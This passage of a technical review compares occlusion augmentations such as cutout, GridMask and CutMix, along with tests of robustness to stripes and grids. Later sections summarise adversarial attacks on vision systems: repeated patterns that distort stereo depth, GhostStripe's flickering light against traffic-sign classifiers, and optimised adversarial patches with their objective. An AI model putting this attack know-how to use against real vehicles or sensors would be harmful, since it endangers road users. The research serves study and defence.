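Zhong and colleagues compared four fills for the erased regions on the same network. Error was 4.31 percent with random values, 4.35 with the average colour of ImageNet, 4.62 with black and 4.85 with white, all lower than the 5.17 percent without erasing. The difference between random values and the average colour is smaller than the variation between training runs, but black and white seem to be worse. Cutout's zeros represent an average colour, so its fill corresponds to the average-colour condition, not to black.

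The fill thus matters less in training than it can in testing, where black squares distort an ordinary ResNet-50's predictions. This is likely because the training labels stay correct. If black squares appear equally often in images of every class, they don't help predict the label, and the network can learn to ignore them.

Changing scattered pixels did not help. Zhong and colleagues set randomly chosen pixels to zero, a form of dropout, or replaced them with random values. Even the mildest settings, with 0.1 percent of pixels dropped or 1 percent replaced by noise, raised the error slightly, to 5.37 and 5.38 percent. At 40 percent noise, the error reached 6.52 percent. They treat this last setting as equal in area to random erasing, but 40 percent is the most an erased rectangle can cover, and the average is far lower. This mismatch does not explain the failure, since every smaller amount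 of noise also raised the error.

DeVries and Taylor's explanation, given in their discussion of dropout, is that neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a network can recover a missing pixel from those around it. A solid square can remove a whole head or wheel, so the network must use other evidence. Removing scattered pixels mostly teaches it to tolerate grainy images, which helps little when the test images are clean.

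### Which region to erase

Cutout began as a method for removing the most important parts of an image. DeVries and Taylor recorded where each image had most strongly activated the network's features, and covered those areas in the next pass through the training set. This often hid heads, legs or wheels. The method worked well, but covering squares at random positions worked just as well and was simpler, so they dropped the targeted version.

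In *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification*, Fong and Vedaldi (2019) covered the most salient 56 by 56 pixel square in each ImageNet image and trained on the covered and uncovered versions together. The best ResNet-50 trained this way reached 76.57 percent accuracy, compared with 76.72 percent with one random square of the same size. They report small advantages for salient squares on three older networks, but these are no larger than the variation between runs. One of these networks scored 75.06 percent with salient squares and 74.95 percent without any covering.

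KeepAugment does the reverse and spares the salient regions. Gong and colleagues calculate how strongly each pixel affects the score of the correct class, and add up these values over every possible square. They then draw random squares until they find one whose total is below the top 40 percent, and erase it. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Side of the erased square | Random position | Salient regions spared |
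|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| 12 pixels | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| 16 pixels | 95.6% | 96.1% |
| 20 pixels | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| 24 pixels | 94.9% | 95.6% |

Sparing the salient regions helped only with larger squares. A small square rarely hides everything that identifies an object, but a 24-pixel square covers more than half of a CIFAR image and can do so. *IPF-RDA* (2025) raises the same concern about random deletion. Finding the salient regions doubled the training time, although using a smaller copy of each image for this step removed most of the extra time.

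Other variants spread the cover out, which makes it less likely to hide the whole object or miss it entirely. Hide-and-Seek divides the image into a grid and hides each cell independently with a fixed probability. As Naveed, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Survey*, describe it, the hidden cells take the average colour of the dataset. By chance, several neighbouring cells can still vanish together. GridMask avoids this by removing squares at regular intervals. If the pattern repeats every d pixels and the visible strip between two holes is r · d pixels wide, the share of the image that stays visible is:

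k = 1 − (1 − r)²

Chen and colleagues chose r = 0.6 for ImageNet, which leaves 84 percent of the image. They vary d and shift the grid at random so that the holes fall in different places each time.

To support this design, Chen and colleagues simulated 100,000 images containing objects 40 to 160 pixels wide. They counted a failure whenever a cover removed or spared at least 99 percent of the object. GridMask failed least often at every hole size, and its lead grew with larger holes. It also gave the highest accuracy of the erasing methods they compared. ResNet-18 reached 96.54 percent on CIFAR-10 with GridMask, against 96.25 percent with cutout and 96.10 percent with Hide-and-Seek.

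Gong and colleagues obtained 97.5 percent accuracy with GridMask on a Wide ResNet, compared with 97.3 for cutout that spared salient regions and 96.9 for plain cutout. Regular spacing therefore seems to work at least as well as calculating saliency, without the extra computation. All of these differences are small, though, and most come from researchers testing their own method against others.

### Keeping or replacing the covered evidence

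An erased region contributes nothing to training, and two further variants try to make use of it. The table sets them beside the others.

| Method | Region changed | New content | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-Seek | Random cells of a grid | Average colour | Unchanged |
| GridMask | Evenly spaced squares | Zeros | Unchanged |
| KeepAugment with cutout | A square outside the most salient regions | Zeros | Unchanged |
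| Patch Gaussian | A random square | The original pixels plus noise | Unchanged |
| CutMix | A random rectangle | Part of another training image | Mixed by area |

*Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) introduced Patch Gaussian, which adds random noise to the pixels inside a square. If the noise is very strong, it hides almost all of the original image inside the square, and the result resembles cutout. A very large square covers the whole image with noise.

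*CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) draws a number λ uniformly between 0 and 1, cuts a rectangle covering 1 − λ of the area of image B, and pastes it into the same place in image A. Each image's share of the label equals its share of the area, as in Patch Mixing. If λ is 0.75, the rectangle is half as wide and half as high as the image, and the label is three quarters A.

Yun and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 300 epochs, or passes through the training set. Accuracy was 76.3 percent without cutout or CutMix, 77.1 percent with cutout and 78.6 percent with CutMix. On CIFAR-100, with a much larger network than ResNet-18, cutout alone did not help. The error was 16.45 percent without it and 16.53 percent with it. CutMix lowered the error to 14.47 percent.

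Much of CutMix's advantage over cutout comes from how it labels the mixed images, not from the pasted pixels. When Yun and colleagues assigned each mixed image wholly to the class with the larger area, CutMix's error rose to 15.89 percent, which undid more than two thirds of the gain. Cutout's error also fell, to 15.61 percent, when they moved a little of the probability in its labels from the correct class to the others.

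### Conflicting results on ImageNet

Early studies disagreed on whether erasing helps on a large dataset. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues trained ResNet-50 for 90 epochs and found slightly lower accuracy with cutout (76.2 percent) than without it (76.4 percent). Fong and Vedaldi trained for 100 epochs and mostly got worse results with Hide-and-Seek than without it, even when they left half of the images whole.

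Fong and Vedaldi then put two copies of each image into the same training batch, one covered and one not. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.40 to 77.02 percent with Hide-and-Seek and to 77.25 percent with six cutout squares per image. The cutout figure is the best result from 15 combinations of square size and number, each run once, so it probably overstates the gain a little. AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012, hardly benefited.

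They concluded that a network must see both versions in one batch. But in the CutMix study, cutout improved accuracy without any such pairing. Training in that study lasted three times as long, and Yun and colleagues observed that cutout and similar methods need more epochs to take effect. The difference in training time seems the simpler explanation for the conflicting results.

Another result from Fong and Vedaldi suggests that covering contributed only part of their gain. They gave the network two separately cropped copies of each image per batch, with nothing covered, and accuracy reached 77.27 percent. Adding cutout raised it to 77.50 percent. With four copies, accuracy was 77.71 percent without cutout and 77.82 percent with it, a difference close to the variation between runs. In this setup, a network that never saw an uncovered image during training did almost as well, at 77.75 percent.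 Uncovered training images are therefore not always necessary, although DeVries and Taylor had considered them important.

### Wider context or familiar rectangles

Zhong and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10 images with half of each image covered. The error was 56.36 percent with random erasing during training and 75.04 percent without it. Guessing would give 90 percent. The test covers were rectangles of random noise with the same range of shapes as the training covers. The error could therefore have fallen because the network learned to recognise objects from partial evidence, or because it learned to ignore noisy rectangles.

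Better accuracy on uncovered images cannot come from familiarity with erased rectangles, because these images contain none. It could, however, come from the network memorising less in general, without using context more widely. DeVries and Taylor found that the network's internal features responded more strongly after training with cutout, with more high activations in the deeper layers. They take this as a sign that the network considers a wider variety of features. But how strongly a feature responds does not show which part of the picture caused the response, or whether the network's answer depends on it.

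Localisation gives more direct evidence. Yun and colleagues trained classifiers on bird photographs using only the species labels, then drew a box around the area that most supported each prediction. A classifier that relies on the head alone will produce a box that is too small. Cutout raised the share of correctly placed boxes from 49.41 to 52.78 percent for ResNet-50, and from 37.12 to 44.83 percent for an older network, which suggests that these networks used more of the bird. On ImageNet, the share rose only from 46.30 to 46.69 percent.

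Yun and colleagues also covered the centre of ImageNet test images with a blank square, or blanked out everything except the centre. CutMix did almost as well as cutout in both cases, although its training images contained no blank areas. *Masked Autoencoders are Robust Data Augmentors* (2022) reports a similar result for a method that replaces parts of a training image with a model's reconstruction. When everything outside a central square was blank, this method gave the lowest error of the three augmentations compared. Evidently, much of the benefit does not require training on blank areas.

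However, CutMix gets a network used to rectangular borders, so these tests don't fully rule out familiarity. Familiarity seems to matter too, since Patch Mixing helped ConvNeXt far more with squares from other photographs than with pasted objects. Both kinds of learning probably occur, but a fair test of the wider one needs covers that differ from the training covers in both shape and fill. The test in which Zhong and colleagues measured a large improvement doesn't meet this condition.

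### Noise, blur and natural occluders

Gontijo Lopes and colleagues tested whether erasing regions during training also helps a network with images degraded in other ways, as it might if it taught the network to rely on more evidence in general. They used standard sets of corrupted images, which include noise, blur, fog and changes in brightness. The table gives results for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Corruption error is relative to training with only flips and crops, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

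| Training | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | Corruption error | Without noise types | ImageNet: clean accuracy | Corruption error | Without noise types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 96.2% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 76.4% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cutout | 97.0% | 1.002 | 0.953 | 76.2% | 1.007 | 1.005 |
| Noise on whole image | 94.1% | 0.887 | 0.995 | 75.6% | 0.898 | 0.991 |
| Patch Gaussian | 96.6% | 0.797 | 0.858 | 76.0% | 0.872 | 0.969 |

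Cutout did not improve overall resistance to corruption in either case. On CIFAR-10 it helped slightly with blur, weather and similar changes, but it must have made the network worse on noise, since the overall figure did not improve. A different square size raised the relative error to 1.265. The Shake-Shake network was an exception, with a relative error of 0.912 after cutout.

Patch Gaussian did better throughout, as expected for noise, since the method trains on it. On CIFAR-10 its benefit extended well beyond noise. On ImageNet, most of the benefit disappeared when the noise types were excluded, and ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell by 0.4 points. These results only partly support the paper's claim to improve robustness without sacrificing accuracy.

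Cutout also did little against deliberate perturbations. Yun and colleagues tested ImageNet models against a simple one-step attack and measured 8.2 percent accuracy for the ordinary ResNet-50, 11.5 percent for one trained with cutout and 31.0 percent for one trained with CutMix. An attack with more steps would probably reduce all three much further. Training on rectangles placed where they do the most harm is a different method that belongs with the defences against patches.

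The evidence for natural occluders is mostly indirect. Zhong and colleagues obtained some of their largest gains in person re-identification, the task of finding the same pedestrian in images from different cameras. On one dataset, the share of searches whose top match was correct rose from 49.86 to 58.14 percent. Other people and objects often hide parts of pedestrians, but the researchers did not score these cases separately. The dataset also has few training images, and the networks overfitted it badly, so reduced overfitting could explain much of the gain.

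Kassaw and colleagues included networks trained with CutMix when they compared real and artificial covers. The type of cover had little effect on the models' overall ranking, but a ranking does not measure how much CutMix helps when real objects block the view. Researchers can also design covers for a particular setting, as in *CA-Cut* (2025), which adapts cutout for robots that navigate beneath crop leaves by placing the masks on and around the keypoints that the model has to locate.

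### Models pretrained on hidden tiles

Most of the studies above trained convolutional networks from scratch with labels. Many large vision transformers instead begin with pretraining that hides much of each image. *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes one such method, the masked autoencoder, which hides a random 75 percent of the tiles and gives the encoder only the rest. A small second network then tries to reconstruct the missing pixels. Researchers usually then train the encoder further on labelled images.

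This resembles random erasing, but it covers far more of the image and uses a different task. The hidden tiles are also left out of the encoder's input, so the encoder cannot adapt to a particular fill. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) compares encoders trained with a new random mask on each pass with encoders trained with one fixed mask per image. Both were pretrained on a 100-class part of ImageNet without crops or flips. A simple classifier on top of the frozen encoder was more than 17 points more accurate with changing masks. The comparison used a single random seed, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. The changing masks seem to provide the variety that augmentation otherwise supplies.

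This training already gives an encoder extensive practice at working from partial evidence, so cutout during later training on labelled images may add less. Cutout could still reduce overfitting to a small labelled dataset, and it could familiarise the encoder with grey or black squares if it has only ever seen tiles removed. That familiarity would matter most for real covers, which also reach the model as pixels.

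Pretrained models also differ in how well they handle missing parts of an image, and their accuracy on whole images doesn't reveal these differences. *Growing to See* (2026) compares ways of enlarging a vision transformer during pretraining, using masked autoencoders and DINOv3, a successor to DINO. In one comparison, the method with the highest accuracy on whole images lost more accuracy than another method when random parts of the input were masked. Neither this experiment nor the one on changing masks added cutout or random erasing to the training, so they don't measure how much erasing still contributes to such models. A direct test would train the same pretrained encoder on labelled images with and without erasing, then compare the two versions on whole images and on images covered in ways not seen in training.

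## Stripes, grids and other repeated patterns

One solid block or many thin stripes can cover a quarter of an image. Stripes leave some of every part of the object visible, so they should remove less evidence than a block does. But they also add many more edges, which a model may process as part of the object.

### The same area as a block and as bars

In a 224 by 224 pixel image, a block of 112 by 112 pixels covers 12,544 pixels, or 25 percent. Seven evenly spaced vertical bars, each 8 pixels wide and as tall as the image, cover the same number of pixels, with gaps of 24 pixels between them. If the image contains a dog's head 50 pixels wide, the block can hide all of it, while the bars hide only 8 to 16 of its 50 pixel columns.

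The border between covered and visible pixels is 448 pixels long for the block and 3,136 for the bars, seven times as long. A three-by-three convolutional filter picks up this border wherever the filter overlaps both sides, which happens at 896 positions for the block (1.8 percent of the image) and 6,272 for the bars (12.5 percent). Later layers build on the filter's responses, so these false edges can affect much of the network.

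The bars can also cause trouble for a vision transformer with 16-pixel tiles. A block that lines up with the tiles covers 49 of them and leaves the other 147 untouched. If the outer bars are 12 pixels from the sides of the image, every bar straddles two columns of tiles and the bars cover a quarter of every tile, so there are no clean tiles to give more weight in attention.

Kassaw and colleagues found a wider gap between people and models when objects were covered by thin lines or tiny squares. This suggests that such covers leave enough evidence to recognise the object, and that models use it poorly.

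### Military vehicles behind bars, rain and snow

In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) tested nine CLIP models on photographs of 18 kinds of military vehicle. They had about 50 photographs of each kind and kept about 30 of them for testing. The models classified the vehicles from captions, without any training on the dataset. The researchers covered the images with uniform grey in five patterns:

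- Slide: a solid area that advances from the left edge.
- Bars: six evenly spaced vertical bars that grow wider.
- Grid: randomly chosen cells of a 10 by 10 grid.
- Rain: thin, nearly vertical streaks.
- Snow: dots 1 to 3 pixels across.

Coverage rose from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 5, and every pattern hid exactly the stated share of the image. With A_i for the accuracy at step i, the study summarises each curve as:

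score = (1 / A_0) · (1 / 20) · Σ (A_i + A_{i+1}) / 2, for i = 0 to 19

The table gives the scores of five models. Each score is the model's average accuracy over all levels of coverage, divided by its accuracy on uncovered images. ResNet-50x4 is an enlarged ResNet-50, and PE-Core is a newer family of CLIP-style vision transformers.

| Model | Uncovered accuracy | Slide | Bars | Grid | Rain | Snow |
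|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50x4 | 34.8% | 72.2% | 50.0% | 48.9% | 32.6% | 38.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 34.8% | 74.8% | 54.5% | 64.5% | 54.7% | 60.0% |
| PE-Core, 90 million parameters | 70.5% | 68.9% | 60.1% | 59.3% | 44.1% | 47.4% |
| PE-Core, 320 million | 81.0% | 78.8% | 81.1% | 76.7% | 62.2% | 60.4% |
| PE-Core, 1.88 billion | 88.5% | 78.6% | 83.7% | 80.1% | 69.3% | 71.4% |

Rain and snow generally did the most damage. With about 80 percent of the image covered, the middle PE-Core model's accuracy fell by 21.6 points behind bars, to roughly 59 percent, and by 60.2 points behind rain, to roughly 21 percent. The model still recognised most vehicles behind the bars, which left only slits, each 3 or 4 percent of the image's width. Some defences against adversarial patches depend on this ability and classify an image from a narrow vertical band.

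Van Woerden and colleagues conclude that dispersed covers are inherently harder than solid ones. They count the bars as solid, although six separate stripes are a repeated pattern. Comparing the slide with the bars therefore comes closest to the example of the block and the seven bars, and the result depends on the model. The two larger PE-Core models and the largest CLIPA model did better with the bars. The other six did better with the slide, ResNet-50x4 by 22 points. Stronger models seem able to use the visible strips, while the added edges seem to hurt weaker models more than the strips help them. The slide is probably also easier at low coverage, when it may hide mostly background.

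Comparing ResNet-50x4 with ViT-B/16 is fairer than most comparisons of convolutional networks and transformers, because both come from the original CLIP work, are similar in size, and had the same accuracy on uncovered images. Their scores were close under the slide, but ViT-B/16 led by about 22 points under rain and snow. With about 540 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of around 2 points, so a gap this large cannot be due to chance.

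The study attributes the transformer's lead to attention. Ignoring covered tiles cannot be the whole explanation, since snow leaves hardly any tile clean. Small dots may also partly average out when the transformer first turns each tile into weighted sums of its pixels. In maps of the regions that drove ViT-B/16's output, however, the emphasis began to spread into the background when rain covered 20 percent of the image, and at 70 percent most of it had left the vehicle. Under the slide, it stayed on the visible part of the vehicle.

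Larger models scored higher in both families. The PE-Core model also averaged 71.8 percent, against 65.1 percent for a CLIPA model of similar size, a lead the study attributes to better training. However, the PE-Core model took images of 336 by 336 pixels and the CLIPA model 224 by 224, so resolution may explain part of the difference.

Van Woerden and colleagues also trained the smaller CLIPA model on 16 photographs of each vehicle. Training only a new final layer raised its accuracy on uncovered images from 55.6 to 84.0 percent but lowered its snow score from 54.0 to 36.0 percent. Training the whole model gave 93.3 percent accuracy and a snow score of 44.5 percent. The paper presents this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

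Much of the trade-off comes from dividing by the uncovered accuracy. Multiplying by that accuracy again gives the average accuracy over all levels of snow, which was 30.0 percent before training, 30.2 percent with the new final layer and 41.5 percent after full training. A user would therefore prefer the fully trained model with or without snow. The new final layer did lower accuracy at some levels of snow. With 30 percent of the image covered, the model scored 43.1 percent with the new layer, compared with 49.1 percent before training. The training images contained no covers of this kind, and van Woerden and colleagues recommend adding them.

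### The inverted stripe in MNIST-C

Stripes also appear in an early robustness benchmark, *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019). It applies 15 kinds of corruption to the test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The stripe corruption inverts the pixels in a vertical band down the middle of the image. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, the new value inside the band is:

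x' = 1 − x

The digits are white on black, so strokes inside the band turn black and the background there turns white. A "3" keeps its shape, but its middle section looks like a photographic negative between two long vertical edges. Inverting the band again restores the original exactly, so the stripe removes no information, and any loss of accuracy must come from the altered appearance.

An ordinary convolutional network's accuracy fell from 99.22 to 91.47 percent, so it made about 11 times as many errors. Other designs did far worse. A capsule network fell from 99.39 to 30.30 percent, and ABS, a classifier based on generative models of the digits, fell from 98.99 to 24.39 percent. Three networks trained to resist small adversarial perturbations scored between 62.54 and 80.20 percent. Mu and Gilmer point out that one network of this type had learned to round pixels to black or white, which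 protects against faint changes but not against swapping black and white.

Mu and Gilmer trained the ordinary network further on 30 corruptions, leaving out the stripe. Its accuracy on striped digits dropped to 75.36 percent, even though the 30 included inversion of the whole image. When they added the stripe to the training, accuracy rose to 98.21 percent. The network could easily learn to handle the stripe when trained on it, but did not learn to do so from related corruptions.

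### How repeated patterns distort distance

A repeated pattern can also cause errors without hiding anything when a machine uses two cameras to judge distance. A nearby point appears at clearly different horizontal positions in the left and right images, and a distant point at almost the same position. The difference, in pixels, is the disparity d. For two parallel cameras a distance B apart, with focal length f in pixels, the depth Z follows from the formula that Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026) use in *Training Deep Stereo Matching Networks on Tree Branch Imagery*:

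Z = f · B / d

To find d, the software takes a point in the left image and looks along the same row of the right image for the best match. If a pattern repeats every s pixels, a shift by one whole period looks the same. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, write this as a matching cost C that is almost equal at regular intervals:

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n · s), for any whole number n

Suppose the cameras are 0.3 metres apart, the spacing on the test vehicle in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), and the focal length is 1,000 pixels. A wall 10 metres away then has a disparity of 30 pixels. If stripes on the wall repeat every 10 centimetres, they repeat every 10 pixels in the image, so several disparities fit about equally well:

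| Disparity | Calculated distance |
|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 15 m |
| 30 pixels (correct) | 10 m |
| 40 pixels | 7.5 m |
| 50 pixels | 6 m |

A mistake of one period could make the wall seem 5 metres too far away or 2.5 metres too close. Engineers have long known about this ambiguity, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists repetitive patterns among the standard difficulties of stereo vision. Neural networks have not removed it. *STEREOFLOW* (2026) and *TRUST-Stereo* (2026), which propose new matching methods, still describe repetitive regions as an open problem.

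*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, a September 2026 announcement from the University of Florida, describes an attack that exploits this weakness. A team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. The pattern made an autonomous vehicle's perception system underestimate the distance to part of the car by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. In the example above, this error corresponds to choosing 40 pixels instead of 30. Sudden braking could endanger the vehicles behind.

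Rampazzi's team, working with two universities in Japan, found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Depending on the pattern, an obstacle could appear too close or too far away. Fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause such errors without any attacker. The announcement establishes that the hazard exists, but it gives no figures for the size or frequency of the errors, so it is unclear how often a vehicle would brake on an ordinary road.

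The team's remedies address the matching step. For conventional algorithms, a software change recognises repeated patterns and stops the system from selecting a wrong depth. For AI models, the researchers changed how the models respond to such patterns. They tested both remedies in simulation and with a real vehicle and sensors. Rampazzi prefers these remedies to training on more examples of troublesome patterns. The MNIST-C results partly support that preference, since training on related corruptions did not prepare the network for the stripe.

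Not every repeated pattern works as an attack. In *DepthVanish*, a small patch with a plainly repeated texture had almost no effect, and the system estimated its distance as 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. One likely reason is that every part of a small patch is near an edge. If the software shifts a patch of five stripes by one period, the stripe at one end has no match, which reveals the error. Leaving regular gaps between the repeated textures made the attack succeed, including on Intel's RealSense, a commercial depth camera.

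The form of the pattern also matters. *PatchPoison* (2026) added small patterns to sets of photographs to spoil the 3D models that software builds from them. Checkerboards did more damage than lines or circles because their many corners produce strong features that the software matches wrongly. The Florida team reports that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. This is compatible with the failure of the plain patch, since placement and design both affect the result.

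### Stripes made by flickering light

An attacker can also put stripes into a camera's image without marking the object. Most vehicle cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of the sensor one after another. If a lamp flickers faster than the eye can follow, people see steady light, but different rows record different moments of the flicker, so the image shows horizontal coloured bands.

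Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, built such a system, GhostStripe, and aimed its light at traffic signs. An algorithm chose the flicker so that the bands would make a sign classifier fail. The system also tracked the approaching car and adjusted the timing to stop the bands from drifting across the sign, which would have made the wrong answers keep changing. One version is designed to cause any wrong answer, while another is designed to cause one the attacker chooses and requires a sensor attached to the victim's car.

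The researchers tested GhostStripe on a real road in daytime, under partly cloudy skies. A car carrying a camera from the reference design of Baidu's Apollo driving system passed a stop sign at about 10 km/h. The classifier was a small convolutional network that the researchers had trained themselves. Without the attack, it classified every test sign correctly. The table gives the average share of video frames on which each version of the attack succeeded.

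| Version | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer | 81.5% | 73.4% |
| Chosen answer ("priority road") | 83.2% | 82.4% |

The paper's main reported rates of 94 and 97 percent come from the best runs and count frames that received the same wrong answer. Coloured stripes that appeared at random caused almost no errors, so the harm came from optimising the stripes. The detector still located the stop sign, but the system misread it.

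The attack has physical limits. Each row of the camera's sensor starts its exposure 30 microseconds after the row above. At an exposure of 1/1000 of a second, a row's exposure overlaps with those of the next 33 rows, and the bands stay fairly sharp. At 1/250 of a second, it overlaps with the next 133, the bands blur together, and the version of the attack that aims for a chosen answer never succeeded. Strong ambient light and distance also weakened the attack. When the sign first came into view, the model gave the chosen answer on only 46.7 percent of frames, compared with more than 80 percent within 25 metres. The triangular yield sign was harder to disguise. In a stationary test, the black-box version that accepts any wrong answer failed on it completely.

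These results apply to one camera model and a simple classifier, not to a complete driving system, which might compare images from several cameras or check signs against a map. Guo and colleagues discuss both of these countermeasures, along with training on striped images and exposing the rows in random order. A global shutter costs more, but it would prevent the bands from forming because it exposes all rows at once. It should also stop a related attack. *Rolling in the Deep*, by Guo and Tan, describes how bands from flickering light disturb the stereo matching that drones use to judge distance.

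## Adversarial patches: choosing the content and place of the cover

GhostStripe's coloured bands did harm because an algorithm had optimised them. An adversarial patch applies the same kind of optimisation to a small solid region, which an attacker can print and put anywhere in a camera's view. The best-known version comes from *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017). It is targeted, meaning that it pushes the model towards a label the attacker chose, and universal, meaning that it works on many different images. The patch doesn't have to cover the object, and it doesn't have to escape notice, because many systems run without anyone checking each image and a person who saw it might take it for art.

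### The patch objective

Let A(p, x, l, t) be the image that results from turning or resizing a patch p by some transformation t and pasting it onto image x at place l. The best patch p* maximises the expected log probability of the target class ŷ:

p* = arg max_p E_{x,l,t} [ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

The expectation E is an average over randomly drawn images, places and transformations. An algorithm estimates it from samples and adjusts the patch's pixels to increase it, leaving the classifier unchanged.

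The attacker can't control the background, the patch's exact position, or the distance and viewing angle. Averaging over images, places and transformations keeps the patch from depending on them.

In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) tested patches with and without such averaging. They first optimised a separate patch for each combination of image, corner and target class. Each patch covered 2 percent of the image and left the main object visible. Inception v3 predicted the target class in 91 percent of cases, but when they moved a patch by a single pixel, it went back to the original class with high confidence. These patches also failed on other images unless they were copied with a border from the original image. Patches optimised over random images and positions worked on new images and at most positions.

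Averaging makes a patch robust only to the conditions that the algorithm samples. For example, Brown and colleagues' printable patch worked best within 20 degrees of upright.

The logarithm also heavily penalizes a patch for cases where it fails almost completely. Suppose one patch gives the target class a probability of 0.9 in half of all cases and 0.001 in the other half, while a second patch always gives it 0.2. The first has the higher average probability, but its average log probability is −3.5, compared with −1.6 for the second, so the second scores higher on the objective. The second patch may still rarely succeed, since a probability of 0.2 is often too low to make the target class the model's answer. A higher score on the objective therefore doesn't always mean a higher attack success rate.

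### Five classifiers and a photograph of a toaster

Brown and colleagues tested their method on five ImageNet classifiers: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They made patches under three conditions:

- One model: they optimised and tested the patch on the same classifier.
- Ensemble: they optimised one patch on all five classifiers and averaged its success over the five.
- Held-out model: they optimised the patch on four classifiers and tested it on the fifth.

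The control was an ordinary photograph of a toaster. For each patch size, the researchers pasted the patch at random places on 400 test images, so a success rate near 50 percent has a standard error of 2.5 points.

The optimised patches were far more effective than the toaster photograph, but they had to be fairly large. According to Karmon and colleagues, a patch needed to cover about 10 percent of the image to succeed about 90 percent of the time, even when the attacker had full access to the model. That is about 71 by 71 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Brown and colleagues also made disguised patches, whose pixels had to stay close to a starting picture such as a tie-dye pattern. These had to cover about 35 percent of the image for a similar result.

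Karmon and colleagues' universal patches were much smaller, covering 2 percent of the image. With pixel values limited to those of a real image, they produced the target class on 74.1 percent of new images. But the task was easier because the patches only had to work on one network, without being rotated or resized. Success also depended strongly on the classes involved. A baseball patch worked on more than 90 percent of images from most classes, while a volcano patch usually worked on fewer than 20 percent. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small patch can more easily imitate a class with a distinctive local texture than one defined by its overall shape.

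In Brown and colleagues' tabletop demonstration, VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana and a notebook as "banana" with 97 percent confidence. After they placed a printed patch on the table, the model classified the new photograph as "toaster" with 99 percent confidence. The banana was still visible, so the change came from what the patch added to the image rather than from what it hid.

VGG16 was one of the five classifiers used to make that patch, so the demonstration doesn't show that the patch works on other models. Brown and colleagues also tried the patch on a phone app they had not used in making it. It had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

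### The salience argument

Brown and colleagues explain the patch's success by the way people train image classifiers. Their argument has four steps:

1. A photograph often contains several items, but its training label names only one.
2. A classifier therefore has to learn to report the most salient item.
3. An optimised patch can be much more salient than any real object.
4. The classifier therefore reports the class of the patch, whatever else is in the picture.

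The first step is true of ImageNet. The second is plausible, but the tabletop result doesn't depend on it. Softmax probabilities add up to one, so a rise in one class's score lowers the probability of every other class. The network could have detected the banana as clearly as before, with no change in the "banana" score, and still given "toaster" 99 percent if the "toaster" score was 4.6 higher than the "banana" score.

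The control supports the third step, since a real toaster had much less effect than the optimised pattern. But if salience means only how strongly a region determines the output, that step nearly restates the result. A better test would measure salience separately from the attack's success.

Karmon and colleagues tried to do this with gradients, which describe how the output would respond to small changes in each pixel. They took images that a patch had made the network misclassify and gradually adjusted all the pixels until the original class returned. If the network had been responding only to the patch, most of the adjustment should have fallen inside it. In some examples, about as much fell outside the patch as inside. In others, most of it fell outside.

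Gu and colleagues made a similar measurement with a patch that covered one tile, or 0.51 percent of the image. The patch accounted for 0.42 percent of the total gradient for the correct class on ResNet-50, slightly less than its share of the area, and 1.98 percent on DeiT-small, about four times its share.

Karmon and colleagues' gradients are evidence against the strong claim that the network ignores everything in the image except the patch. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, go too far in taking the result to have invalidated the salience claim itself. Gradients measure sensitivity to small changes, and a region can be responsible for an answer without being sensitive in this way. Replacing the patch with the original pixels restores the original answer, so the patch does determine the output.

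### Object detectors

Based on the salience argument, Brown and colleagues also expected an object detector to label their patch as a toaster and recognise everything else as usual. A detector reports every object it finds, each with a box around it, so it does not need to choose the most salient one.

In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested the original toaster patch on Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies each one. In their example, the patch had no effect on the other objects. They attribute this to the number of regions, about 20,000 per image, far too many for a patch designed to change a single classification.

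They then optimised new patches against the detector, targeting both the boxes and the class labels. A small patch in the top left corner reduced Faster R-CNN's mean average precision, a score for finding and labelling objects correctly, from 75.1 to about 1 percent. The detector often reported only the patch. The original patch evidently failed because Brown and colleagues had optimised it to fool classifiers, and detectors have no general protection against patches.

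However, Liu and colleagues' method has a serious flaw. Sharma and colleagues explain that it did not keep pixel values within the range an image can contain, so nobody could print or display the resulting patch, and the scores are for an input that no camera could produce.

### Attacks on attention

A later attack on transformers avoids this flaw and gives the idea of salience a more definite meaning. In a vision transformer, each tile produces a query q and a key k, both lists of numbers. The attention weight that tile i gives to tile j depends on how well the query of i matches the key of j:

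α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

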